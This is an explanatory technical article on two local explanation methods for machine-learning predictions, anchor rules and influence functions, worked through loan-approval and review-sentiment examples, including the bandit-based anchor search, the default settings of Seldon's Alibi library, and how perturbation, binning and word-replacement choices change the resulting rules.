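# Anchor rules and influence functions as explanations of single predictions

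## What an anchor and an influence score each explain

Anchors and influence functions are methods for local explanation, which means they explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model rather than the model as a whole. An anchor is an if-then rule about the input. As long as the rule holds, the prediction almost always stays the same, whatever else in the input changes. An influence function gives each training example a score that estimates how far that example moved the model towards or away from the prediction.

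The model being explained is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A lender might want one that sorts loan applications into good and bad risks. The lender starts with training data on past loans, each with its features (credit score, income, loan amount) and a label, the known outcome. The classifier uses adjustable numbers called parameters or weights to turn features into a prediction. A simple model has a few dozen parameters, while a large neural network has billions. For each training example, a loss measures how far the prediction is from the label. For a loan that defaulted, the loss is near zero if the model rated default nearly certain and large if it rated the loan safe. Training searches for parameters that minimize the average loss over the training data. The lender then freezes the parameters and can run the model on new applications.

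A prediction depends on the input and on the model's parameters, which come from the training data. "Why did the model refuse this application?" can therefore mean either which parts of the input are enough for this output, with the model held fixed, or which training examples moved the model towards that output, with the input held fixed. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) discuss both questions along with a third about the model's internal components. They argue that methods for all three share their techniques and differ mainly in perspective. They make a good case about the techniques, but the perspective matters more to someone who has to act on an explanation, because a fact about the applicant's credit score and a fact about somebody else's loan from years ago call for different actions.

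### From weighted words to rules

Anchors grew out of LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), an earlier method that the same researchers, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For text, they measure how much each word counted for or against the prediction.

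*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) showed how LIME's word weights can mislead readers, using a neural network that rates the sentiment of reviews. The network rated "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight, which was accurate for that sentence. But a list of weights doesn't show where the weights stop applying, so a reader who applied this one to a sentence with "not good" would expect "not" to make the rating more positive, when it makes it more negative.

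The anchors for the two sentences are pairs of words. The network predicts positive when "not" and "bad" are both present, and negative when "not" and "good" are. A rule is an anchor when enough of the altered inputs that satisfy it, 95 per cent in the paper's examples, keep the original prediction. Every condition in a rule has to hold, so readers can tell when it applies. They know they can conclude nothing from the first rule about a sentence that contains "not" but lacks "bad".

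An anchor does not show how much each word contributed to the prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the word "attribution" only for methods that divide a prediction into contributions from each feature, which excludes rules. Their survey also gives a reason to treat those contributions with caution. It cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey trace much of this disagreement to choices that users rarely see, including the distribution from which a method draws altered inputs. Anchors also depend on that distribution, so a rule that holds under one way of altering inputs may fail under another. When Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with another method, they drew altered inputs for both from the same distribution.

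### From outliers to training examples

Influence functions are older than anchor rules and come from robust statistics, the study of how far an estimate shifts when some of the data are wrong or extreme. For example, the mean and median of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 are both 5. Adding the value 1,000 raises the mean to about 171 but the median only to 5.5. The statistician Frank Hampel developed a general measure of this sensitivity in his 1968 doctoral thesis and in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974). The measure is essentially the first derivative of an estimate with respect to the data. Cook and Weisberg used the idea in the 1980s to find the points that dominate a regression.

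Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions to machine learning. Hampel wanted to know whether an estimator was safe to use, while Koh and Liang wanted to trace a prediction back to the training examples most responsible for it. *Concept Influence* (2026) credits Grosse and colleagues with scaling the method up to large language models in 2023. *Traceprop* (2026) lists current uses of tracing predictions to data, including debugging, data valuation, copyright and privacy analysis, and machine unlearning (removing the effect of chosen data from a model).

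Koh and Liang start by asking how the prediction would change if a given training example had not been there. The direct way to find out is to delete the example, retrain, and compare the two models on the query example, which is the input and output being explained. The difference is the leave-one-out effect. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that measuring it for every example takes one training run per example. For a lender with 10,000 past loans and a model that trains in one minute, that would take about a week.

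Training also usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) criticize traditional attribution methods for ignoring this randomness. Comparing one run that includes an example with one that leaves it out mixes the effect of deleting the example with random variation between runs.

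An influence function uses the gradient and the Hessian of the loss to estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes. One can picture each training example as pulling the parameters in the direction that would lower its own loss. At the minimum of the average loss these pulls cancel, so removing one example leaves a net pull on the parameters.

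How far the parameters then move depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes the curvature of that loss. The parameters move only a little where the loss curves steeply, because a small move is enough for the remaining examples to restore the balance, and much further where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. Combining the shift in the parameters with the gradient of the loss on the query example gives the change in that one prediction.

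The mean of the five numbers above gives an example that can be checked by hand. It can be treated as a model with a single parameter *m*, where the loss on each number *x* is half the squared distance, ½(*m* − *x*)². The average loss is smallest at *m* = 5. There the loss on the number 9 has a slope of 5 − 9 = −4 and a curvature of 1. The negative slope means that the 9 raises the mean. Dividing the size of the slope by the curvature and by the number of examples gives 4 ÷ 1 ÷ 5 = 0.8, so deleting the 9 should lower the mean from 5 to 4.2. Retraining, which here means averaging the other four numbers, gives 4. The estimate falls short because it treats the deletion as a tiny change in weight, but the 9 is one of only five numbers. With 10,000 numbers, the shortfall would be 0.01% of the effect. Neural networks are a harder case because their loss has no single minimum.

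### What each method needs

Finding an anchor requires model calls, which are evaluations of the model on single inputs, and a perturbation distribution, which is a way of producing altered versions of the input. The alterations have to act on features that people can read. The features inside the sentiment network were unreadable, so Ribeiro and colleagues altered words instead. For tabular data, they held the features in the rule fixed and filled in the others from a validation set, so whoever runs the search should have some realistic records but does not need the training data. The search does not require access to the model's inner workings, and the 2018 paper gives anchors for a translation system, an image classifier and a collection of 400 decision trees.

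Computing an influence score requires the parameters, their gradients and the training data. The standard method also requires a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, so it can't be used on those 400 trees. According to *Traceprop*, most existing tools make one or two extra passes over the whole training set before they can trace anything, which often takes more compute than the fine-tuning run (the further training of an existing model) that they examine.

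*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) separates parties who can rerun the training, parties who hold saved versions of the model from during training, and parties who hold only the finished model. Influence functions can work from the finished model, which makes them more widely usable than retraining, but most outsiders still lack the access they require. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) gives the example of data providers who seek compensation and want to know how much their records contributed to a commercial model; they depend on what its developer discloses. Even when a model's weights are free to download, nobody can compute a gradient for a training record they do not have. A regulator who can only query a lender's model could look for an anchor, but would need the lender's cooperation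 to get an influence score.

### Which question calls for which

An anchor answers the question of which changes to the input would leave the prediction the same. *Questioning the AI* (2020), a study of what users want to know, calls this question "How to still be this". Its counterpart, "How to be that", is about which changes would produce a different prediction. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, match "How to still be this" to anchors, and *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) still lists it among the types of explanation a system may offer.

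Liao and colleagues interviewed nine doctors and research nurses about a planned system for predicting adverse events in patients, and collected 54 questions. All nine asked why the system would make a given prediction, six asked how to lower a patient's risk, and five asked about the training data. "How to still be this" was not among the four categories the team prioritized. Those who asked about the data did not request influence scores. One wanted to know the demographics and medical conditions of the patients in the training set, and the team addressed such questions with facts about the data's source, size and make-up.

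Nine clinicians in one project are weak evidence, but the result is believable. People who check models are more likely than clinicians to use these methods. An auditor may want to know whether one feature determines a prediction regardless of the others, and can use an anchor to find out. A developer who suspects that wrongly labelled records caused a strange output needs influence scores, because an anchor would not help find those records.

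### One refused loan

Ribeiro and colleagues found a very short anchor for loans made through the website Lending Club. If the applicant's FICO score, the standard American credit score, is 649 or lower, their model predicts a bad loan. Their model consisted of decision trees. Suppose a lender instead uses a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per feature, and the same rule holds. An applicant with a score of 612 asks for $15,000 to install solar panels. The model predicts a 91 per cent probability of default, and the lender refuses the loan.

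The anchor consists of the credit score alone. If the score stays at 649 or below while the income, amount and purpose of the loan vary, the model still predicts a bad loan at least 95 times in 100. In this invented case, the five old loans with the highest influence scores all paid for solar panels and ended in default, and all the borrowers had credit scores above 690. Such a list is quite possible because solar loans are rare in the data, so few other examples counteract a change in the weight for that purpose, and because a default by a borrower with a good score has a high loss and therefore a large influence. Without the most influential of the five, the predicted probability of default would have been an estimated 90 per cent.

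Both answers are right, although the rule does not include the loan's purpose and none of the five loans satisfies the rule. The five old loans raised the predicted risk slightly, but the credit score was enough for a refusal even without them. If the lender discovered that the five records were false, deleted them and retrained the model, it would almost certainly refuse this applicant again. If someone with a score of 700 applied for a loan for solar panels, the anchor would not apply, and the same five loans could change the decision.

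But the refused applicant probably wants to know what to change. Although a low credit score is enough for refusal, a higher one may not be enough for approval. One anchor that Ribeiro and colleagues found for a good loan in the Lending Club model combines a score between 649 and 699 with a loan of between $5,400 and $10,000. An applicant who raised her score to 660 and asked for $15,000 again would meet neither this rule nor the one for refusal. Her question, "How to be that", calls for a counterfactual explanation, which is meant to show the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction.

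## Finding an anchor step by step

Suppose a lender uses a simple model that approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and meets at least one of three other conditions: she has no past default, she owns a home, or she has held her job for a long time. One applicant meets all four conditions, and the model approves her loan. An anchor for this approval is a subset of those four facts that is almost always enough for the model to approve the loan.

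Each fact is a predicate, a condition on a single feature, such as "income is high". Four predicates can be combined into 16 rules, from the empty rule, which has no predicates and applies to everyone, to the full rule, which includes everything the lender knows about the applicant.

In this example, the altered applicants come from the perturbation distribution D, in which the four features are independent and each is true with probability 1/2.

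### Precision and coverage

Precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying a rule that receive the original prediction. Coverage is the probability that an altered input satisfies the rule at all. If *f* is the model, *x* the applicant, *A* the rule and *z* an altered input drawn from D, the definitions that Ribeiro and colleagues give amount to

prec(*A*) = P( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), given that *z* satisfies *A* )

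cov(*A*) = P( *z* satisfies *A* )

Half of the altered applicants have a high income, so the rule "income is high" has a coverage of 0.5. The model refuses such an applicant only if the other three conditions all fail, which happens with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.125. The precision is therefore 0.875. Adding "no past default" rules out the remaining refusals and raises the precision to 1, but halves the coverage.

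| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 0.4375 | 1 |
| No past default | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income is high | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| No past default and owns a home | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Income is high and no past default | 1 | 0.25 |
| All four predicates | 1 | 0.0625 |

The full rule has perfect precision and is useless, because it applies only to applicants exactly like this one. Among rules that are precise enough, Ribeiro and colleagues therefore prefer the one with the highest coverage. Their problem is to

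maximize cov(*A*) subject to P( prec(*A*) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

This formula allows for two kinds of error. The threshold τ limits how often the prediction may change, so at τ = 0.95, up to 5 in 100 of the altered inputs that satisfy the rule may receive a different prediction. The risk δ allows for sampling error. A black-box model doesn't reveal a rule's precision directly, so the search estimates it from a limited number of altered inputs, and an unrepresentative sample can make a poor rule look good. Setting δ to 0.05 means accepting a 5 per cent risk of this.

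The anchor in the loan example depends on τ. At τ = 0.85, the anchor is "income is high", which has the highest coverage of any rule that meets the threshold. At τ = 0.95, that rule's precision is too low, and the anchor needs a second predicate. Adding "no past default", "owns a home" or "long employment" gives a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25, so the three rules tie.

### Why an exact search is infeasible

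With 16 rules, one can compute the precision of each and choose the best rule. But the number of rules doubles with each added feature, so a table with 12 features gives 4,096 rules for each person, and a 50-word review gives about 10¹⁵. Even one rule's exact precision is hard to compute, because for an arbitrary model it requires running the model on every altered input that satisfies the rule.

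*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) proves that these two difficulties compound each other. It studies a close relative of the anchor problem, in which the goal is to find the smallest set of features that keeps a network's prediction with a given probability. This problem is complete for the complexity class NP^PP, where "NP" comes from the choice among all possible sets and "PP" from the counting needed to check any one of them. In the loan example, the smallest set is also the rule with the highest coverage, because each added predicate halves the coverage.

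The exact search remains hard even for simpler models. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can find the smallest such set for a decision tree in polynomial time, meaning a time that stays manageable as the tree grows. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) has a similar result for linear models, under a comparable assumption. Allowing exceptions makes the linear case harder. A fast algorithm can find the smallest strictly sufficient explanation of a linear model, which allows no exceptions, but once some are allowed, an exact method has to count them.

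Accepting a nearly shortest rule does not make the problem much easier. According to the same 2025 paper, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for general classifiers can guarantee a set of features within a factor of *d*^(1−α) of the smallest, where *d* is the number of features and α is any positive number. A rule that lists every feature is already within a factor of *d*, so a fast algorithm can guarantee little improvement over it.

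These are worst-case results, and most models that people want to explain are probably not worst cases. Precision is also much easier to estimate than to compute exactly. The anchor search estimates it by sampling and looks at only a small part of the space of rules, so it does not guarantee that the rule it returns has the highest coverage.

### Adding one predicate at a time

The simplest version of the search starts from the empty rule. In each round, it forms every rule that adds one predicate to the current rule, estimates each one's precision, and keeps the best. It stops when that rule's precision reaches τ.

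For the approved applicant, the first round has four candidates. "Income is high" has the highest precision, at 0.875, compared with 0.5 for each of the others. At τ = 0.85, the search can stop there. At τ = 0.95, it continues to a second round and extends "income is high" with each of the three remaining predicates. Adding any one of them completes an anchor.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, describe this process as moving from general rules to specific ones, with coverage falling and precision rising. Adding a predicate to a rule can never raise its coverage. It usually raises precision, but can also lower it. For example, the sentiment network rated the review "This movie is not bad" as positive, but a rule that requires only the word "bad" could well be less precise than the empty rule.

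Some software, such as Seldon's open-source explanation library Alibi, also tests the empty rule before adding any conditions. If a model approves 99 per cent of all altered applicants, the empty rule is precise enough at τ = 0.95, and the code returns it with a coverage of 1. The user then learns that the approval did not depend on anything particular to this applicant.

### Choosing the best candidate with few samples

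In each round, the search has to find the most precise candidate rule without wasting model calls. Drawing the same number of samples for every candidate would be inefficient, because a few dozen are enough to tell a precision of 0.9 from one of 0.3, while telling 0.95 from 0.94 takes thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat each round as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown odds. Each candidate rule is an arm. To pull it, the search draws one altered input that satisfies the rule and runs the model on it. The pull scores 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes, so an arm's average score is the precision of its rule.

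The goal of the anchor search is to identify the best arm by the end, and payouts along the way don't matter. A gambler, by contrast, wants to win money while learning the odds. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2025) explains the choice of algorithm by this difference. The well-known upper confidence bound method (UCB) suits the gambler's goal, while LUCB, a variant that also uses lower bounds, suits identifying the best arm.

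The anchor search uses a version of LUCB that Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*, analysed under the name KL-LUCB. It keeps an estimated precision for each candidate along with a lower and an upper confidence bound, and repeats four steps:

1. Take the candidate with the highest estimated precision as the leader.
2. Among the others, take the one with the highest upper bound as its rival. This is the candidate that could still most plausibly turn out to be better.
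3. Draw another sample for each of the two and update their estimates and bounds.
4. Stop once the rival's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the leader's lower bound.

Candidates that are clearly worse soon stop receiving samples. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan compared this targeted sampling with "racing", which samples all remaining candidates equally and drops the worse ones along the way, and found strong evidence in favour of targeting.

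The "KL" in the name stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For an observed share *p* and a possible true precision *q*, it is

d(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This is zero when *p* and *q* are equal and grows as they move apart. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) gives the upper bound after *n* samples as the largest *q* for which *n* × d(*p*, *q*) is at most a limit β, and the lower bound as the smallest such *q*. The limit rises slowly as sampling goes on, and is higher with more candidates or a smaller δ. In Seldon's code it starts at about 12.7 for four candidates and δ = 0.05.

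Suppose that 88 per cent of the samples for "income is high" keep the approval, against 52 per cent for its closest rival, "no past default". With β held at 12.7 for simplicity, the bounds develop as follows:

| Samples for each rule | Lower bound, "income is high" | Upper bound, "no past default" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

After 50 samples each, "no past default" could still be the better rule by a wide margin. After 200 samples each, the two intervals no longer overlap. With ε = 0.1, the search stops at around 100 samples each, when the intervals still overlap by 0.09. This takes about half as many model calls, but "no past default" could still be slightly better than the chosen rule.

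An earlier version of the method, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also added one predicate at a time, but it used Hoeffding bounds to decide when one candidate was better than the rest. A Hoeffding interval is equally wide whatever the estimate, while a KL interval narrows as the estimate approaches 0 or 1. KL bounds are therefore tighter for anchors, which all have a precision close to 1. If a rule keeps the prediction in all 100 of its samples, the KL lower bound at β = 12.7 is 0.88, and the Hoeffding bound is 0.75.

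The 2016 version also had a different goal, which was to find the shortest rule that was precise enough, because short rules take less effort to read and usually cover more cases. But two rules of the same length can differ widely in coverage. In an American data set, for example, "country is the United States" covers most people, while "occupation is farming" covers few.

### Keeping several rules at once

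Adding the best predicate in each round can produce a needlessly narrow rule, because the search never removes a predicate. Suppose another model checks paperwork. It accepts applications from self-employed people who sent business accounts and from employees who sent payslips, and rejects the two mismatches. One self-employed applicant sent accounts and owns a home, though the model ignores home ownership. If each of these three features is independently true half the time, then "self-employed", "sent accounts" and "owns a home" each have a precision of 0.5 on their own, so the search picks the first one by chance. If it picks "owns a home", it ends with all three predicates and a coverage of 0.125, although "self-employed and sent accounts" has perfect precision and twice the coverage.

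Ribeiro and colleagues reduce this danger with a beam search, which carries the *B* best rules from each round into the next. With *B* = 10, the search keeps all three rules after the first round of the paperwork example and finds the right pair in the second. For a 50-word review, the second round has at most 490 candidates, since any of the 49 other words can be added to each of the ten rules. The search can still miss an anchor if every path to it includes a rule that ranks below tenth.

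KL-LUCB needs only a small change to pick the ten best candidates. It draws samples for the candidate in the current top ten with the lowest lower bound and for the candidate outside the top ten with the highest upper bound, since these two are the most likely to be in the wrong group.

Beam search also lets the algorithm optimize coverage directly. It tests each of the *B* rules against τ and keeps the valid anchor with the highest coverage so far. It then discards every candidate whose coverage is no higher, because adding predicates cannot increase coverage. The search ends when no candidates remain.

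For the approved loan at τ = 0.95, the beam search takes two full rounds. The first round keeps all four single predicates, but none is precise enough. The second round has six pairs, and the three that include "income is high" qualify, each with a coverage of 0.25. Any rule with three predicates would cover only 0.125, so the search stops. At τ = 0.85 it stops sooner, because "income is high" qualifies in the first round and every pair covers less.

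### Confirming the winner against the threshold

The most precise candidates in a round may still fall short of the required precision τ, so Ribeiro and colleagues compare τ with the lower and upper bounds on each surviving rule's precision. If τ lies between them, they draw more samples until the lower bound rises above τ and the rule qualifies, or the upper bound falls below τ and the rule fails.

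Rules with a precision close to τ need the most samples to confirm or reject. With δ = 0.05 and the simplest form of the bound in Seldon's code, it would take nearly 1,200 samples to confirm that "income is high", which has a precision of 0.875, meets τ = 0.85. Seldon's code uses a weaker test, which accepts a rule if the observed share is at least τ and the lower bound is above τ − 0.05. About 150 samples would be enough for this test in the same example. At a threshold of 0.95, however, the test gives confidence only that the true precision is above 0.90, which is less than a user would expect from the formal definition.

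The search can fail to find an anchor in a table with numerical features. When the full rule reproduces the input exactly, it keeps the prediction, so the search always finds an anchor. But a predicate on a numerical feature usually fixes a range, such as an age between 28 and 37, and if the prediction changes within that range, even the full rule may have a precision below τ. Seldon's code then returns a rule that is not an anchor, along with a warning and a "success" flag set to false. The flag is worth checking when the code runs on many inputs at once, because the output otherwise looks like any other rule.

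### The settings and what they do

Ribeiro and colleagues used the same four settings throughout their 2018 experiments and left for later work an analysis of how much the results depend on them. People who install a library may get different settings without noticing. Seldon's reference page for Alibi's version for tables, *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*, lists different defaults for three of the four.

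| Setting | Ribeiro and colleagues | Seldon | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision threshold τ | 0.95 | 0.95 | Fewer exceptions, but longer rules with lower coverage |
| Beam width *B* | 10 | 1 | Less risk of missing a better anchor, but more model calls |
| Tolerance ε | 0.1 | 0.15 | Fewer model calls, but a greater chance of keeping a slightly worse candidate |
| Risk δ | 0.05 | 0.1 | Fewer model calls, but less confidence in each decision |

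In Alibi, the paper's precision threshold τ is the parameter "threshold", and "tau" is the tolerance ε. Copying τ = 0.95 from the paper into "tau" therefore makes the search accept almost any candidate in each round.

Ranking the candidates wrongly does less harm than confirming one wrongly. If ε is large and the search keeps the wrong candidate, the final rule still has to reach τ, so the user probably gets a rule that is longer than necessary but not imprecise. The risk δ applies separately to each ranking and each confirmation. A search with several rounds makes several of these decisions, so the chance of an error somewhere in the search can be higher than δ.

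Beam width is the most important difference in the table. With *B* = 1, Alibi runs the simple search that adds the best predicate in each round and cannot go back, as in the paperwork example. Ribeiro and colleagues' own code for text also departs from the 2018 definition. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) found that by default it looks for the shortest anchor, as in 2016, rather than the one with the highest coverage. They point out that coverage can require a lot of computation and that users often have no collection of texts to measure it on. Anyone who reports an anchor should therefore name the software and its settings as well as the method.

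### Several anchors for one prediction

At τ = 0.95 the approved loan has three equally good anchors, and an explanation usually shows only one. With *B* = 10, Seldon's code would choose among them by coverage, which it estimates from 10,000 altered inputs. All three have a true coverage of 0.25, so tiny random differences between the estimates determine the choice. With *B* = 1, the choice depends only on the order in which the code lists the candidates.

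If the applicant is shown "income is high and no past default", she may conclude that her payment record counted and her house did not, even though the model treats the two identically. An anchor shows that its predicates are enough for the prediction, but not that the features it leaves out are irrelevant, or even that each of its predicates is necessary. Lopardo and colleagues prove that an exhaustive search with exact precisions would never include a word the model doesn't use, but they show that the released code, which works from samples, sometimes does.

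Ties are common when the model is confident. Lopardo and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of three sets of reviews, and ran the released code ten times on each review the model rated positive. According to their theory, the anchor should consist of the words with the largest weights, after an adjustment for how rare each word is. They measured the overlap between the anchor and those words as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for the film site IMDB. For reviews the model rated positive with a probability below 0.75, the averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. Lopardo and colleagues explain that a confident prediction stays the same even when many words are removed, so many short rules qualify and the code picks one at random. Running the search several times with different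 random seeds can show whether an anchor is one of many.

Predictions close to the decision boundary have the opposite problem. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whom their model predicted to earn more than $50,000 a year, with a probability of only 0.57. His anchor needed nine predicates, including his age group, race, occupation and country. Such a rule shows that almost any change would alter the prediction, but it applies to hardly anyone else.

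Changing D can also change the anchor, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Suppose "no past default", "owns a home" and "long employment" are each true 80 per cent of the time in D instead of half the time. An altered applicant with a high income then lacks all three with a probability of only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so "income is high" alone reaches a precision of 0.992 and becomes the anchor even at τ = 0.95. The model still refuses every applicant who has a high income and none of the other three, but such applicants are rare in D.

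Lopardo and colleagues found the same effect in text. They used a model that rates a review as positive if it contains both "very" and "good". The anchor for "Food is very good!" is these two words. But if "very" occurs five times in a review, it usually drops out of the anchor. The released code deletes each word outside the rule with probability one half, so it deletes all five copies in only 1 case out of 32, and "good" alone has a precision of about 0.97.

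Two anchors generated for different inputs can both apply to the same input and give different predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues thought such conflicts unlikely. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments on income, recidivism and loan data with four kinds of model, generating an anchor for every input in the validation sets. It found conflicts for every data set and every model.

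The definition allows anchors for opposite predictions to overlap. Suppose one anchor for approval covers half of all inputs and another for refusal covers a fifth, both with a precision of 0.95 under the same D. Every input that satisfies both is an exception to one of them. Exceptions make up 5 per cent of the inputs each anchor covers, so the overlap can be as large as 0.025 + 0.01, or 3.5 per cent of all inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest alerting the user to a conflict and perhaps raising the precision threshold τ. At τ = 0.99, two anchors with these coverages could overlap on at most 0.7 per cent of all inputs.

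## Choosing the perturbations, feature bins and threshold

An anchor describes how a model behaves on altered inputs. The person running the search chooses how to fill in the features outside the rule, where to cut numerical features into ranges, and how many exceptions to allow. The software uses defaults for anything left unset, and each of these choices can change the rule.

### Filling in the rest of a table row

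For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues copy all the features outside the rule from a single record in the validation set. These features fit together because they come from one real person, but they may not fit the features in the rule. For example, the adult income data, a standard set of census records, has separate columns for relationship, marital status and sex. If a rule requires only "relationship is husband", the search may copy the other columns from the record of an unmarried woman. The model's prediction for the resulting contradictory record still counts towards the rule's precision.

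Such combinations probably make rules longer. The nine-predicate anchor for the man near the $50,000 boundary includes "husband", "married" and "male". Among real people, "husband" nearly always implies the other two, but in the search it also covers altered people who are single or female, so the rule may need all three predicates to reach τ. Redundant predicates in an anchor are a reason to look at the altered inputs.

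One remedy is to merge columns that determine each other into a single feature. Another is to draw only complete records that satisfy the rule, so that every altered input describes a real person. But a long rule may then match few records, and a rule can qualify because its features are correlated with the ones the model uses. Suppose a model approves loans on income alone, and 96 per cent of home owners in the records have a high income. If the search draws complete records, "owns a home" has a precision of 0.96 and qualifies as an anchor at τ = 0.95, although the model ignores home ownership. If the search instead copies the income from a random record, the precision falls to the share of high incomes among all applicants.

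The better distribution depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know which features the model uses should break the correlations, even though this creates some odd applicants. Someone who wants to predict decisions about real home owners should keep the correlations.

### Cutting numbers into ranges

A rule that requires a credit score of exactly 612 would cover almost nobody, so the software divides numerical features into ranges, or bins. In Seldon's *anchor tabular*, the default edges are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a sample of the training data. These edges depend only on the data, so the model's decision may change in the middle of a bin.

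Suppose a model refuses every applicant with a score of 649 or lower and approves everyone else. A tenth of applicants score 620 or lower, a fifth 649 or lower, and a quarter 660 or lower. If a predicate can name only one bin, an applicant with a score of 612 gets a different result for each set of edges:

| Lowest bin | Precision | Coverage | Anchor at τ = 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660 or lower (quarters) | 0.8 | 0.25 | No |
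| 649 or lower (the model's own cut-off) | 1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 620 or lower (tenths) | 1 | 0.1 | Yes, with half the possible coverage |

When the score is split into quarters, the search finds no anchor, even though the model follows a one-line rule. Adding predicates doesn't help, because the model uses only the score. Splitting the score into tenths gives a rule that is valid but too narrow, though software that can join neighbouring bins would recover the cut-off at 649.

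For decision trees, *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) uses all the thresholds at which a tree tests a feature as the bin edges, so *n* thresholds give *n* + 1 bins. The tree cannot distinguish two values in the same bin, so the full rule always has a precision of 1. But a large collection of trees may test one feature at hundreds of thresholds, which makes the bins very narrow.

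Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2020), in *Improving Anchor-based Explanations*, instead learn the bin edges from data using the minimum description length criterion. They add an edge only where the better separation between classes justifies the extra bin. Amoukou and Brunel (2022) proposed Minimal Sufficient Rules, which Lopardo and colleagues describe as similar to anchors for tabular data but able to handle continuous features without bins.

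The exceptions to a rule can reveal a badly placed bin edge. Seldon's library stores examples of altered inputs that satisfied the rule but received a different prediction. If most of them have scores between 650 and 660, the edge at 660 is too high.

### Replacing words

For text, Seldon can replace the words outside a rule with the placeholder "UNK" (for "unknown"), with similar words of the same part of speech, or with words that a language model predicts for the gap. The 2018 paper describes using similar words, but Lopardo and colleagues found that its authors' released code lacks this option. That code inserts the placeholder by default and offers the language model BERT as an alternative.

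The choice affects which words the anchor includes. Suppose a model rates "The soup was excellent" as positive only because of the word "excellent". The placeholder replaces that word in about half of the altered copies, which changes the rating, so the anchor has to include it. If the search uses similar words instead, "excellent" may become "superb" or "great". The rating then stays positive, and the search may return an empty rule. A language model can also hide the word's importance, because most of the words that fit a gap in a favourable review are favourable too. In Seldon's library, a higher "temperature" or a longer list of candidate words makes the replacements more varied.

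Replacing words with the placeholder "UNK" creates meaningless sentences that can fool a classifier, as Lopardo and colleagues point out. This matters little for a model that only counts known words, since the replacement then has the same effect as deleting the word. But a neural network that processes whole sentences may respond to the placeholders themselves. A quick check is to run the network on a text made up only of placeholders. If it confidently gives the original label, a very short anchor may only reflect how the network treats placeholders.

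Replacing words with a placeholder also never adds a word, so no altered copy of "The food is good" contains "not good", and the anchor may be "good" alone. A reader who applies that rule to "The food is not good" makes the kind of mistake that anchors were meant to prevent. Delaunay and colleagues proposed rules that can also require a word to be absent, such as "good" without "not".

Unnatural sentences can still be informative. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a system that answers questions about pictures. The system answered "dog" when asked which animal a photograph featured, and the anchor was the word "What". It gave the same answer to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" Nobody would ask this, but the answer shows how little the system used the words after "What".

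### What the search selects in simple text models

It is hard to prove that an explanation method works on a large neural network. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, argue that one can at least check the method on models simple enough to understand without it. Their main analysis, *A Sea of Words*, covers models that count words and give rarer words more weight. It replaces the usual search with an exhaustive search over every set of words in the text to make the proofs possible.

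Lopardo and colleagues first prove that the placeholder method keeps or replaces each word outside the rule with equal probability, independently of the others. An altered text therefore contains all *k* words of a rule with probability 2⁻ᵏ, whichever words they are. Coverage is 0.5 for one word, 0.25 for two and 0.125 for three, so the shortest rule always has the highest coverage. This holds only when coverage is measured over altered copies of one text. Across real reviews, "good" has much higher coverage than "scrumptious", although both are single words.

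For a model that requires several words to be present, the exhaustive search finds exactly those words, unless one of them occurs too often, like "very" in the earlier example. All *m* copies of a word disappear with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so at τ = 0.99 the anchor can omit a word only if it has at least seven copies. Omitting several repeated words raises the chance that at least one disappears completely. If one word has five copies and another has six, at least one copy of each survives with a probability of about 0.954, so at τ = 0.95 the anchor can omit both.

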